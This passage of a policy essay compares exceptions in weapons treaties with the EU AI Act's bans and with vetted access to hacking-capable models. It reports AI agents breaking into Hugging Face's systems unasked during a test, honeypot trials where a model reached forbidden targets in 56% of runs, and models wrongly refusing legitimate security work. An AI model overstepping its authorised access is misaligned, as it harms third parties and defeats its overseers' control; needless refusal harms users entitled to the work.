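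Genuinely defensive programmes can also come close to what the treaties prohibit. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported on three secret American projects. The Central Intelligence Agency built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. The Pentagon assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment and produced harmless bacteria, to find out whether a terrorist could do the same without being noticed. Military intelligence planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, to check whether the American vaccine would still work.

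The US government said that all three were defensive and therefore legal. The bomblet is the hardest to defend, because Article I's ban on weapons and means of delivery has no exception for protection. The ban covers equipment designed to use germs "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", so a government lawyer could answer that a copy built for testing defences has no hostile purpose. That may be right, but a rival state that found the bomblet would have to take the government's word for it. The United States made this worse by leaving the projects out of the yearly reports that members exchange about their biodefence work.

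The quantity test is also weaker for biology than for chemistry. A factory needs tonnes of precursor to make tonnes of mustard gas, but bacteria multiply, so a test tube of them can be enough to start a weapons programme. Even if a government's purpose is peaceful, some of its staff may not share it. A few weeks after the newspaper's report, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army biodefence laboratory. He killed himself before a trial, and a panel of scientists later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

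If a ban on an AI capability had an exception for "protective purposes", safety researchers could keep building dangerous models for tests, but each test would leave a model file that anyone who stole it could use just as well.

### Peaceful nuclear energy, peaceful bombs and submarines

The NPT, in force since 1970, divides states into those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and all others. Members in the second group promise not to make or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" and to accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.

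The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations and for bombs. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while a bomb typically uses about 90%. A plant that makes reactor fuel can make bomb material if its operators run the product through the centrifuges again. Iran argues that Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives it a right to enrich. The United States replies that the article doesn't mention enrichment and applies only to states that meet their other obligations. By June 2025 Iran had enriched more than 400 kilograms of uranium to 60%, far above what its power station needs. That month the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The right to peaceful use had allowed Iran to do most of the enrichment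 needed for a weapon, though it had not by then been shown to have built one.

The drafters of the NPT also expected people to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering. Article V promised members without nuclear weapons the benefits of such explosions at a low price that excluded the cost of research, though the nuclear powers would keep control of the devices. The United States carried out 27 explosions to study their use in digging harbours and releasing natural gas. The Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred, some of them to put out fires at gas wells. But the craters were radioactive, and conventional methods were usually cheaper. The nuclear powers never carried out an explosion for another state under Article V. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) would ban all such explosions. It isn't in force, but NPT members agreed in 2000 to interpret Article V in light of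 it.

India, which never joined the NPT, showed the problem with treating some nuclear explosions as peaceful. In May 1974 it set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India said it had kept its promise of peaceful use because it considered the explosion peaceful. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, told an Indian news agency that the device had been a bomb. Supplier countries responded to the 1974 test by forming a group to control nuclear exports.

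A nuclear device for digging a harbour is physically a bomb, and whoever holds it can quickly decide to use it as a weapon. The NPT's drafters therefore made no exception for peaceful devices when they banned non-nuclear-weapon states from having nuclear explosives. They did not apply anything like the general purpose criterion, which judges an item by its intended use, to an object whose only function was the dangerous one.

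The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses of nuclear energy, such as powering submarines, partly because Italy and the Netherlands were interested in nuclear-powered ships in the 1960s. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state may therefore withdraw nuclear material from inspection while the material is fuelling a naval reactor. The state must promise not to use the material in a weapon, keep the IAEA informed of its total amount and composition, and put it back under safeguards when it returns to peaceful use.

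The risk is that a state could use some of the uninspected fuel in a bomb. American and British submarines use weapons-grade uranium, and a single reactor core is thought to contain several hundred kilograms of it. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope in highly enriched uranium as enough for one device. The problem was theoretical for decades because no state used the provision. Australia now plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, and Australia and Brazil have both been negotiating arrangements with the IAEA. In late 2025 the United States also agreed to support South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines.

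Australia says it will receive the fuel in sealed reactors that would be difficult to open unnoticed, and that it will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. China objects that the deal moves tonnes of weapons-grade material to a state without nuclear weapons. Australia's safeguards may well be adequate in its own case, but the precedent is a greater worry, because a state that makes its own fuel could claim the same exemption without the safeguard of sealed reactors supplied from abroad.

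### Loopholes, or the price of membership

Critics can say that every exception here has sheltered, or could shelter, something its treaty was meant to prevent. Governments wrote most of these exceptions and also decide, at least at first, whether their own conduct qualifies. Russia classed the Moscow gas as law enforcement, and the United States its bomblet as defence. An exception also gives a cheat a lawful reason to own the equipment.

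Defenders of the exceptions can point out that the chemical convention has 193 parties and the other two treaties have nearly as many. Without the exceptions, few states would have given up chlorine, vaccines or nuclear power, and poorer states in particular wanted access to technology in exchange for accepting inspections. The exceptions also replaced a worse arrangement, in which many states joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol with what Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Hoover Institution, calls "hefty reservations". A number of those states kept a right to retaliate with gas. The chemical convention permits no reservations to its articles, so states that wanted an exemption had to negotiate one openly, and it then applied to everyone on the same terms.

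The defence is strong for industry and medicine, but it doesn't cover every permitted purpose. Brazil wanted the right to make peaceful nuclear explosives itself, which Article V did not offer, and stayed outside the NPT until 1998. Italy and the Netherlands wanted an exemption for nuclear submarines and joined, but they never built such a submarine, and other states can now use the exemption. Negotiators can't easily predict which concessions will bring in members, and concessions are very hard to withdraw once the treaty is in force.

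The exceptions that have caused the most trouble tend to be those where the permitted use relies on the harm mechanism itself. Police want tear gas because it hurts people's eyes, and an engineer digging a harbour with a nuclear device wants the explosion. In such cases, an outsider has little besides the setting and the user's word to judge the purpose by. An ink maker, by contrast, wants thiodiglycol to dissolve a dye and has no use for the poison it can be made into. Naval fuel only partly fits this pattern, since a submarine needs heat, not a blast, but it causes trouble because nobody inspects it.

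Trabucco thinks AI is harder to ban than chemical agents, which she says "could be clearly identified and banned". That was true of sarin but not of chlorine or thiodiglycol, and the general purpose criterion exists because it isn't true of most toxic chemicals. Her better argument is that chemical stockpiles could be counted, whereas algorithms leave few physical traces.

Even so, some AI exceptions should be easier to write than others. An anaesthesia student doesn't need a model that can design a nerve agent, so a developer might be able to remove that ability and keep most of the useful ones. A penetration tester, however, needs a model that can break into computers. An exception for her would resemble the one for tear gas, and it would depend on who she is and whose network she attacks.

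## The European Union's banned AI practices and their exceptions

The European Union's AI Act already contains bans of this kind, with exceptions and exclusions for police, soldiers and researchers. Article 5 lists the banned practices. Eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a July 2026 amendment adds two more from 2 December 2026. They concern manipulation, surveillance and sexual images, and none mentions weapons, but most are mechanism-based. Face recognition, for example, stays legal for unlocking a phone.

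### The eight original bans

Most of the bans cover supplying a system in the EU as well as using it. The table follows the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated version by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Biometric data are personal data derived from someone's body or behaviour, such as an image of a face.

| Practice | Mechanism | Harm or condition required | Exception in the text |
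|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | They distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to | None |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Taking advantage of age, disability or a social or economic situation | As for manipulation | None |
| Social scoring | Rating people over time by their social behaviour or personality | Bad treatment in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to the behaviour | None |
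| Crime prediction | Assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime | The assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| Face scraping | Building or expanding face recognition databases | Untargeted collection from the internet or security cameras | None |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring people's emotions | At work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
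| Biometric categorisation | Sorting individuals by their biometric data | To infer race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data, and some police work |
| Live face recognition | Identifying people remotely and in real time | In public spaces, for law enforcement | Three police aims, under conditions |

Only the first two bans require significant harm, and a reasonable likelihood of it is enough, so a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. The regulator doesn't always have to prove what the developer intended, because a system can break these rules through its effect. Suppose a shopping assistant learns that people in debt accept expensive loans late at night, and starts offering them loans at that hour. The ban on exploiting vulnerability could apply even if no engineer planned this. Under a design test like the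 one for blinding lasers, the company could argue that it had built the assistant to sell shoes. The ban on manipulation raises some of the same difficulty because it includes the word "purposefully".

Whether the ban on social scoring applies depends on how people use the score. A bank may judge a loan application by the applicant's repayment record, but a landlord who rejected a tenant because software rated her quarrelsome on social media would probably break the rule.

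The word "solely" in the ban on crime prediction leaves a gap like the one that "sole" left in the 1899 gas declaration. A supplier might try to escape the ban by adding another kind of data to a personality profile. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) also exclude predictions about locations from the ban. A program may therefore mark a street as dangerous, although residents will probably see more police as a result.

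The ban on emotion recognition depends on the setting. A shop may not use AI to read its employees' moods, except for medical or safety reasons, but Article 5 doesn't stop it from reading its customers' moods. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, an employer that breaks this rule is still responsible if the supplier's terms of use forbade the practice.

### When police may scan faces in public

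The last of the eight bans, on live identification, has by far the longest exception. The ban covers only the use of these systems, so companies may still build them and sell them to the police.

The ban applies only to remote identification, in which people take no active part. The European Commission gives the example of ceiling cameras in a metro station. A ticket gate where passengers deliberately present their faces doesn't count. The identification must also happen live or without a significant delay, and the Commission generally treats a delay as significant once the person has probably left the place. Public spaces include concert halls and shops but not websites, prisons or border checkpoints. A shop that scans for thieves on its own behalf falls outside this ban because it isn't acting for the police, but data protection law still applies.

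Suppose police want to use cameras at the entrances to a city festival to look for a man wanted for drug trafficking, who will probably attend. They first need a national law that allows live identification by police, which is otherwise illegal. The AI Act lets each member state decide whether to pass such a law. A state that does must send it to the Commission within 30 days of adopting it, and the law may be stricter than the Act but not looser. Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs that let them decide not to apply some of these rules.

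The search must then serve one of three aims:

- finding victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying someone suspected or convicted of a listed offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country

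The list has sixteen entries. Many are violent crimes, including terrorism, murder and grievous bodily injury, rape, kidnapping and hostage-taking, armed or organised robbery, hijacking, and crimes that the International Criminal Court can try. Others concern trafficking in people, drugs, weapons, nuclear material or human organs, and the sexual exploitation of children. The remaining entries are environmental crime, sabotage, and membership of a criminal organisation involved in any of the other offences.

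Drug trafficking is on the list of offences for which the police may use live facial recognition to find a suspect, if the maximum sentence is long enough. They may not use it to identify a shoplifter, or to check everyone entering a festival against a general list of wanted people. The search has to target particular individuals, although the police don't always need to know their names. If they have evidence that a terrorist group plans an attack at a certain time and place, they may look for its members using a database of their faces.

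Before first using the system, the police must assess how it affects people's rights and register it in an EU database. They must also limit each search to the time, area and people strictly necessary, and consider whether a less intrusive method would work.

A judge or an independent authority must approve each live search in advance. In the European Commission's view, a prosecutor who supervises the investigation is not independent enough. The police may install the cameras without this approval.

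In an emergency, the police may start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the images, the results and any database they built for that search.

A face recognition match alone can't justify a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, such as imprisonment. Two trained people must also confirm each match, unless this would be disproportionate under EU or national law. But this rule is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which the 2026 amendment postponed for face recognition from August 2026 to December 2027. The police must report each live search to two regulators, who send the Commission yearly figures.

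### A banned march in Hungary

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to ban events that break a law against portraying homosexuality to children, and to use face recognition to identify people who attend anyway. Attending a banned event is a petty offence punishable by a fine. The best-known target was Budapest Pride, which went ahead that June despite a police ban.

Suppose police film such a march and compare the marchers' faces with a database while it is under way. The street is public, and the European Commission says that untargeted filming of a demonstration with body cameras counts as remote. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security, and the Commission cites police measures at demonstrations as an example of crime prevention. This counts against an argument the government could make, that the ban doesn't apply because a petty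 offence isn't a crime and the police therefore aren't enforcing criminal law.

If the ban applies, none of the three exceptions fits. The marchers are not missing, attending a march is not on the list of offences, and a fine is far below the four-year minimum. A march doesn't in itself threaten anyone's life. Evidence that someone plans to attack the marchers would justify looking for the attacker, but not identifying everyone else. The national law can't create another exception either, because a member state can't add new aims to the three in the Act.

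The ban doesn't apply if the police record the march and identify people the following week, because the marchers have gone home by then and the identification is no longer live. If officers photograph a marcher and immediately send the picture to a database, the Commission says only that this may be illegal, depending on the circumstances.

The distinction between real-time and delayed face recognition matters little to a protester, because a fine that arrives by post a week later can deter her from the next march just as well. Article 5 bans only real-time identification here, though other rules still restrict delayed identification, including data protection law and, from December 2027, the postponed requirements for high-risk systems. Limiting the ban this way makes sense if the main danger is that police will follow people through a city, but much less sense if it is that people will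 be afraid to protest.

### Licence or narrow exception

Civil liberties groups such as European Digital Rights wanted a complete ban, and the European Parliament voted for one in June 2023. National governments insisted on exceptions in the final negotiations that December.

The campaigners regard the exceptions as a licence for surveillance. Police who want to use the exceptions have a reason to buy cameras, and once the cameras are in place, a government can pass a law to use them more widely, up to the limits of the Act. Some of the permitted aims can also be interpreted broadly. A "foreseeable" terrorist threat could last for months, and a protester who damages a pipeline might count as a saboteur in some countries. Outsiders can't easily check how police use these powers, since police systems are registered in a non-public section of the EU database and the Commission's annual reports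 contain only aggregated figures.

Governments can answer that the exceptions are narrow and supervised. The European Commission says the permitted aims must be "strictly, exhaustively, and narrowly defined", and rules out scanning streets for general crime prevention or crowd management. Police must name an aim for each search and get approval from someone outside the police, and they can use the exceptions only in countries that have passed their own law allowing it.

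The text mostly supports the governments on live identification. Its exception, like the one for tear gas in policing, lets police use the mechanism the ban targets, but with more supervision. The critics have a better case about what the ban doesn't cover at all, particularly delayed identification and national security.

### Armies, spies and laboratories

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the purpose, so it can cover a private contractor working for an intelligence agency but not a soldier who uses a military system for ordinary police work. If a company offers the same face recognition system to the police and an intelligence agency, it has to make the system comply with the Act, but the agency may still use it for national security.

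The national security exclusion has some limits. The EU's Court of Justice defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, and says that a government can't escape EU law just by invoking it. But the court gives terrorism as an example of a threat to national security, and terrorism is also one of the offences for which police may scan faces. Police therefore need a judge's approval to scan faces for a terrorist suspect at a railway station, but an intelligence agency using the same cameras to look for the same man may not need it under the Act.

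This exception is much broader than the permitted purposes in the chemical and biological weapons treaties, because armies don't have to meet any conditions. Stopping states from using AI to develop weapons would require a separate agreement.

The Act has two exclusions for research. One covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The other covers all research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except tests in real-world conditions. A psychologist may therefore study how people respond to subliminal messages from an AI system. But a city that tests live face recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival must follow the Act, including its special rules for real-world tests.

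The post *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, on the forum LessWrong, objects that Article 5 therefore leaves companies free to build the forbidden systems in-house. It also argues that regulators can act only after the harm has become measurable, and that companies may treat fines as a cost of doing business. The first point is right, and the same gap would be serious in a rule against a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because a thief could copy the model before its release. The second is overstated, because several of the bans require no harm and nearly all of them make it illegal even to put the system on the market.

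### Guidelines, fines and enforcement

The Commission published its guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. They aren't binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but regulators rely on them. The German regulator's web page *Prohibited practices*, for example, bases its overview of the bans on them.

A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to the web guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. The threat of a fine is weaker for the police, because each member state decides how far its regulators may fine public bodies.

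Regulators could impose these penalties from 2 August 2025. About six months later, none had announced any action under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Companies may have quietly withdrawn illegal systems, and six months is a short time for a complicated investigation. But the Forum also found that several authorities in the same country were responsible for enforcing different bans. The 2026 amendment partly addresses this by giving the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

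### Intimate images and child abuse material

The two new bans come closest to a rule about what an AI system can do. One concerns systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and the other concerns child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the amendment, says that "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, had made an explicit ban urgent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

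The drafters faced the usual dual-use problem, because an image generator that has learned to draw human bodies for anatomy lessons or swimwear advertisements can probably also draw a real person naked. The regulation states that the ban shouldn't stop developers from building the ability to make images. It forbids a company from supplying such a system in only two cases.

In the first, making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. This is a design test, and it covers the typical nudification app.

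The second covers systems built for something else if they meet two conditions. The system's design, training, capabilities or features must make the forbidden material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The system must also lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct observed or reported misuse. A provider with adequate safeguards is therefore exempt even if its system could make the forbidden material without them.

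The regulation gives examples of safeguards:

- removing harmful material from the training data
- training the system to refuse
- filtering users' requests and the system's output
- restricting how people may use the system
- detecting abuse
- letting people report forbidden material and acting on their reports

No fixed combination of safeguards is compulsory, but they must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, even when users try foreseeable ways to get round them. A filter that was adequate in 2026 may therefore be inadequate two years later, even if the law has not changed. The phrase "sufficiently reduce" comes from the regulation's explanatory introduction, while the wording of the ban itself is "reliably prevent", which sounds stricter. If testers get one forbidden image from ten thousand attempts, a company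 and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate.

Suppose a company offers a general image generator with no filters, and testers repeatedly get nude pictures of a politician by typing a simple request. The company breaks the rule even though it never advertised this use. A company with good filters probably complies even if a user finds an unexpected way round them, provided it fixes the problem once someone reports it. Somebody who downloads an openly released model, retrains it to undress people in pictures and offers the result to others becomes the provider of a system with a forbidden purpose. The original developer may not be in breach if the retraining was a significant technical modification.

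Whether a user breaks the rule depends on their purpose. An advertising agency breaks it by setting out to make a forbidden image, however good the generator's safeguards. It doesn't break the rule if it is making lawful pictures and a badly protected generator produces a forbidden one by accident. It is less clear whether the rule covers private individuals, because the Act doesn't apply to purely personal, non-professional use of AI. The European Commission says that criminal activity doesn't count as purely personal, so whether the rule covers a student who makes a fake nude of a classmate may depend on whether national law treats this as a crime.

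Several uses stay legal. Adults can consent to intimate images, but the provider of a system meant for making them must have a reliable way to collect and show that consent. Doctors may make images of a patient who can't consent, for example in an emergency. The ban on non-consensual images doesn't cover cartoonish pictures, or edits that change the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture without exposing more of the person. For child abuse material, the exception covers police investigations and people who test whether a system can produce it, if national law gives them a defence.

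This wording could be adapted for a ban on AI help with nerve agents. Unlike the laser protocol's wording, it would cover general-purpose models, but not those with good safeguards. A regulator would find it harder to apply to nerve agents than to images, because a forbidden image is itself the harmful product and an investigator can recognise it on a screen. The investigator would need expert judgement, or trials like those that measure uplift, to find out whether a page of chemistry would help a novice make a poison.

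A failure could also do far more damage. A safeguard that fails once in ten thousand attempts might be acceptable for images, although the person depicted would still suffer, but not for instructions that could be used to kill thousands of people. Openly released models are a further difficulty, because the regulation requires corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, and a provider can do very little about copies people have already downloaded.

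## Keeping the legitimate uses of a restricted AI capability

Under the EU's rule on intimate images, a general image generator stays legal if its safeguards reliably prevent it from producing the forbidden images. A similar rule for nerve agents or hacking would probably block more legitimate work, because safeguards strict enough to stop criminals would also block chemists and security researchers. Even without a law, developers already have to choose between limiting a dangerous capability to vetted users and trying to remove it from the model.

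### Measuring what a restriction costs

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call the problem the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" because nearly every measure against misuse also hinders good uses. They divide misuse into three stages: someone acquires the capability, uses it to cause harm, and may then face punishment. Restrictions on a capability apply at the first stage, before anyone knows what the person will do, so they tend to be blunt. A website that removes a fake nude can look at the picture, but a filter on users' requests can check only their wording. It may refuse any mention of "breast stroke" and still accept "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid", which describes blood without using the word.

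Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer to act at the later stages where that works. They think restricting a capability is most justified when misuse does severe harm, later measures are weak, and the restriction can target the people who misuse it. Nerve agents meet the first two conditions much better than fraudulent emails do, because a mail provider can still block an email but a city can do little about gas once it has been released. In the journal version, *Protecting society from AI misuse* (2025), Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel keep the argument and point to a restriction outside AI, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

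To compare restrictions, the 2023 paper multiplies two ratios:

- Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

The first ratio divides the harm a capability does by the good it does before anyone intervenes. In the printed formula, the second ratio divides the percentage of harm a restriction prevents by the percentage of legitimate value it destroys, so a high number is good. If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the harm prevented outweighs the value lost. In their prose, Anderljung and Hazell invert the second ratio, so a low number is good. The example below follows the printed formula.

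In a hypothetical month, a model receives 10,000 lawful requests for code that exploits software flaws and 100 such requests from criminals. Each lawful request is worth $100 to a security team, and each criminal request leads to $5,000 of damage. The lawful requests are worth $1 million in total and the criminal ones cause $500,000 of damage, so the Value Ratio is 0.01 × 50, or 0.5. The developer can refuse everybody, or check its users and refuse only those who look suspicious. We assume that a refusal stops the work completely, whoever asked.

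| | Refuse everybody | Refuse suspicious users |
|---|---|---|
| Misuses caught | 100% | 80% |
| Lawful uses caught | 100% | 5% |
| Targetedness Ratio | 1 | 16 |
| Harm prevented | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Lawful value lost | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio | 0.5 | 8 |

Refusing everybody fails, even though it stops every criminal. The targeted rule lets 20 criminals through and still does far more good than harm.

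The second ratio depends on the average effect on a misuse, which shrinks when refused criminals get the same code from another model. If half of them do, the effect falls by half and the targeted rule scores 4. If all of them do, the rule scores zero, however accurately the developer identifies them.

For the worst harms the formula is less helpful, because one of its inputs is a guess. Suppose people ask a model 10 million lawful biology questions worth $10 each, and one more question helps somebody start an epidemic that costs $10 billion. The Value Ratio is then about 100, and even a ban on all biology questions passes. If that question has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an epidemic, the ratio is 0.1 and the ban fails. Nobody knows that probability to within a factor of 1,000. A targeted restriction is less sensitive to this uncertainty, because it can pass under either assumption.

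### Who gets the dangerous version

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra is an example of how a developer tries to target a restriction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety rules. This means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In expert tests, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer.

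OpenAI's answer is *vetted access*, in which a developer gives a restricted capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. The company began such a programme, now called Daybreak, in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). A small group of testers was the first to get full access to Astra's hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

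By late November the programme had two tiers above ordinary public access. The table follows OpenAI's own help pages.

| | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | No application | Individuals, organisations and governments | Businesses, but not individuals |
| Intended work | Code review, patching, planning defences | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, checking patches | Penetration testing, developing exploits |
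| GPT-6 Sol, a less restricted model | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard refusals | Standard refusals, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| Specialised hacking models | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval |

The difference between Blue and Red access matters more than the difference between Blue and public access, at least for attack techniques. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the Blue version completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6 Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95.0%. Blue access removes the filters around the model, but the model itself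 still refuses most attack work.

One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a tool that gets past the password store on an Apple computer and decrypts the browser's saved cookies. A thief would want this tool, and so would a security tester hired to find out what a thief could steal. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in both versions, and GPT-5.6 Cyber complied.

OpenAI says an individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18, pay for a subscription, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Daybreak isn't available in every region. An organisation may have to describe its security work and the tasks it wants help with. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. As with the general purpose criterion in the chemical weapons treaty, someone has to judge whether the stated purpose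 is the real one.

Here that judge is OpenAI, which weighs the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion probably favours a large security company over a lone researcher who studies hospital pumps. If OpenAI rejects an applicant, its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it, according to the company's troubleshooting page.

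Anderljung and Hazell defend this kind of secrecy. Criminals can avoid a check more easily once they know how it works, just as drivers slow down for a speed camera they know about. Secrecy is reasonable for a company's fraud filter, but it is harder to accept if a law makes the company's approval the only legal way to get the capability, because a researcher can't contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. European police who want to scan faces in public at least have to persuade a judge or an independent authority. OpenAI also sells the access it approves, and Fortune reports that the company regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI has a strong interest in avoiding a disaster, but unlike an outside regulator, it could lose sales by refusing applicants.

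OpenAI lists monitoring and legal attestations among its controls. Approval doesn't include "zero data retention" by default, which means that a company doesn't store its customers' prompts. Customers who have that arrangement and want GPT-6 Cyber must first set up a separate system of safety checks and connect only from approved internet addresses. OpenAI also applies stricter limits and wider monitoring to accounts it considers higher risk. This follows another of Anderljung and Hazell's suggestions, to judge users by their pattern of requests, because a single request rarely reveals much.

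Users can lose approval without misusing the capability if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying key registered. To regain it, they must apply again, with no guarantee of success. OpenAI can also withdraw access for breaches of its policies.

### Chemists and biologists

A drug-design model raises the same difficulty as a hacking model, but its dangerous output is easier to measure. MegaSyn is a program that proposes new drug molecules and normally penalises toxic ones. In 2021 two researchers reversed the penalty so that it favoured them. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it had listed more than 40,000 toxins, and it predicted that some were deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

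Anderljung and Hazell propose keeping such models on the developer's servers, where a filter can withhold any molecule above a set level of predicted toxicity. Researchers who need the withheld results, for example to develop an antidote, could apply for approval. The owner would log each output and who asked for it, so that police could investigate before an attack as well as afterwards. Most drug designers would hardly notice the filter, because they don't want very toxic molecules, though there are exceptions, including some cancer drugs.

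A poisoner with a list of molecules still needs chemicals and a laboratory. Anderljung and Hazell think controls on chemical suppliers and laboratories probably matter more than controls on the model. Such controls can stop a suspicious order while leaving the model's explanations available to students. A hacker doesn't need to buy any regulated ingredients, so there is a stronger reason to restrict the model itself in that case.

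### Wrongful refusals, and trusted users that overstep

OpenAI reported that when testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security, but it didn't say how often. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can calculate the Targetedness Ratio.

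Most of the other evidence is anecdotal. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledges that filters on GPT-5.6 Sol can block legitimate defensive work. It also acknowledges that security researchers complained of persistent refusals even from an earlier specialised model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, which completed 57.3% of the advanced requests in the company's test. Jared Atkinson, technology chief at the security company SpecterOps, says that GPT-5.6 Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not finished after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI published his remark in its announcement, so it isn't neutral evidence, but it suggests how much researchers can lose when a model refuses their requests.

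Vetting can also fail for administrative reasons. OpenAI discovered a fault in its identity checks, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologised and called the fault its own error. In a thread on the company's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user says they had been approved for more than a month, lost access through this fault and then failed the new check. Another describes the same experience. Nobody has independently confirmed these reports, but they fit what OpenAI admits. Even a correct system would have to approve people quickly, since a company under attack can't wait for a second application.

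Misuse by approved users is much harder to observe. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and outsiders can't easily tell what they do with it. The company acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, "whether from misuse or misalignment". Someone else could also take over an approved user's account, which is presumably why OpenAI requires physical keys.

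The best-known case of a trusted party causing harm in 2026 involved OpenAI. During a company test of hacking skill that summer, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Identity checks would not have prevented this, because nobody had asked the agents to attack the site. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as intentional, so their framework doesn't cover this case.

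OpenAI has since tested for this behaviour with "honeypots", tempting targets the model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. According to OpenAI's 5 November announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company has also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits researchers set. The honeypot result is encouraging, although OpenAI ran the test on its own model. A legal exception would need conditions on the system as well as on its user.

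### Taking the knowledge out

If a developer could remove a dangerous skill completely, it wouldn't have to decide whom to trust. Before training, it can try *data filtering*, which means deleting material on a dangerous subject from the training data. Clifford notes in *Preventing AI Misuse* that OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures before it trained the image generator DALL·E 3. A developer can't filter the data of a model it has already trained, but it can try *unlearning*, which means training the finished model further until it performs badly on the chosen subject.

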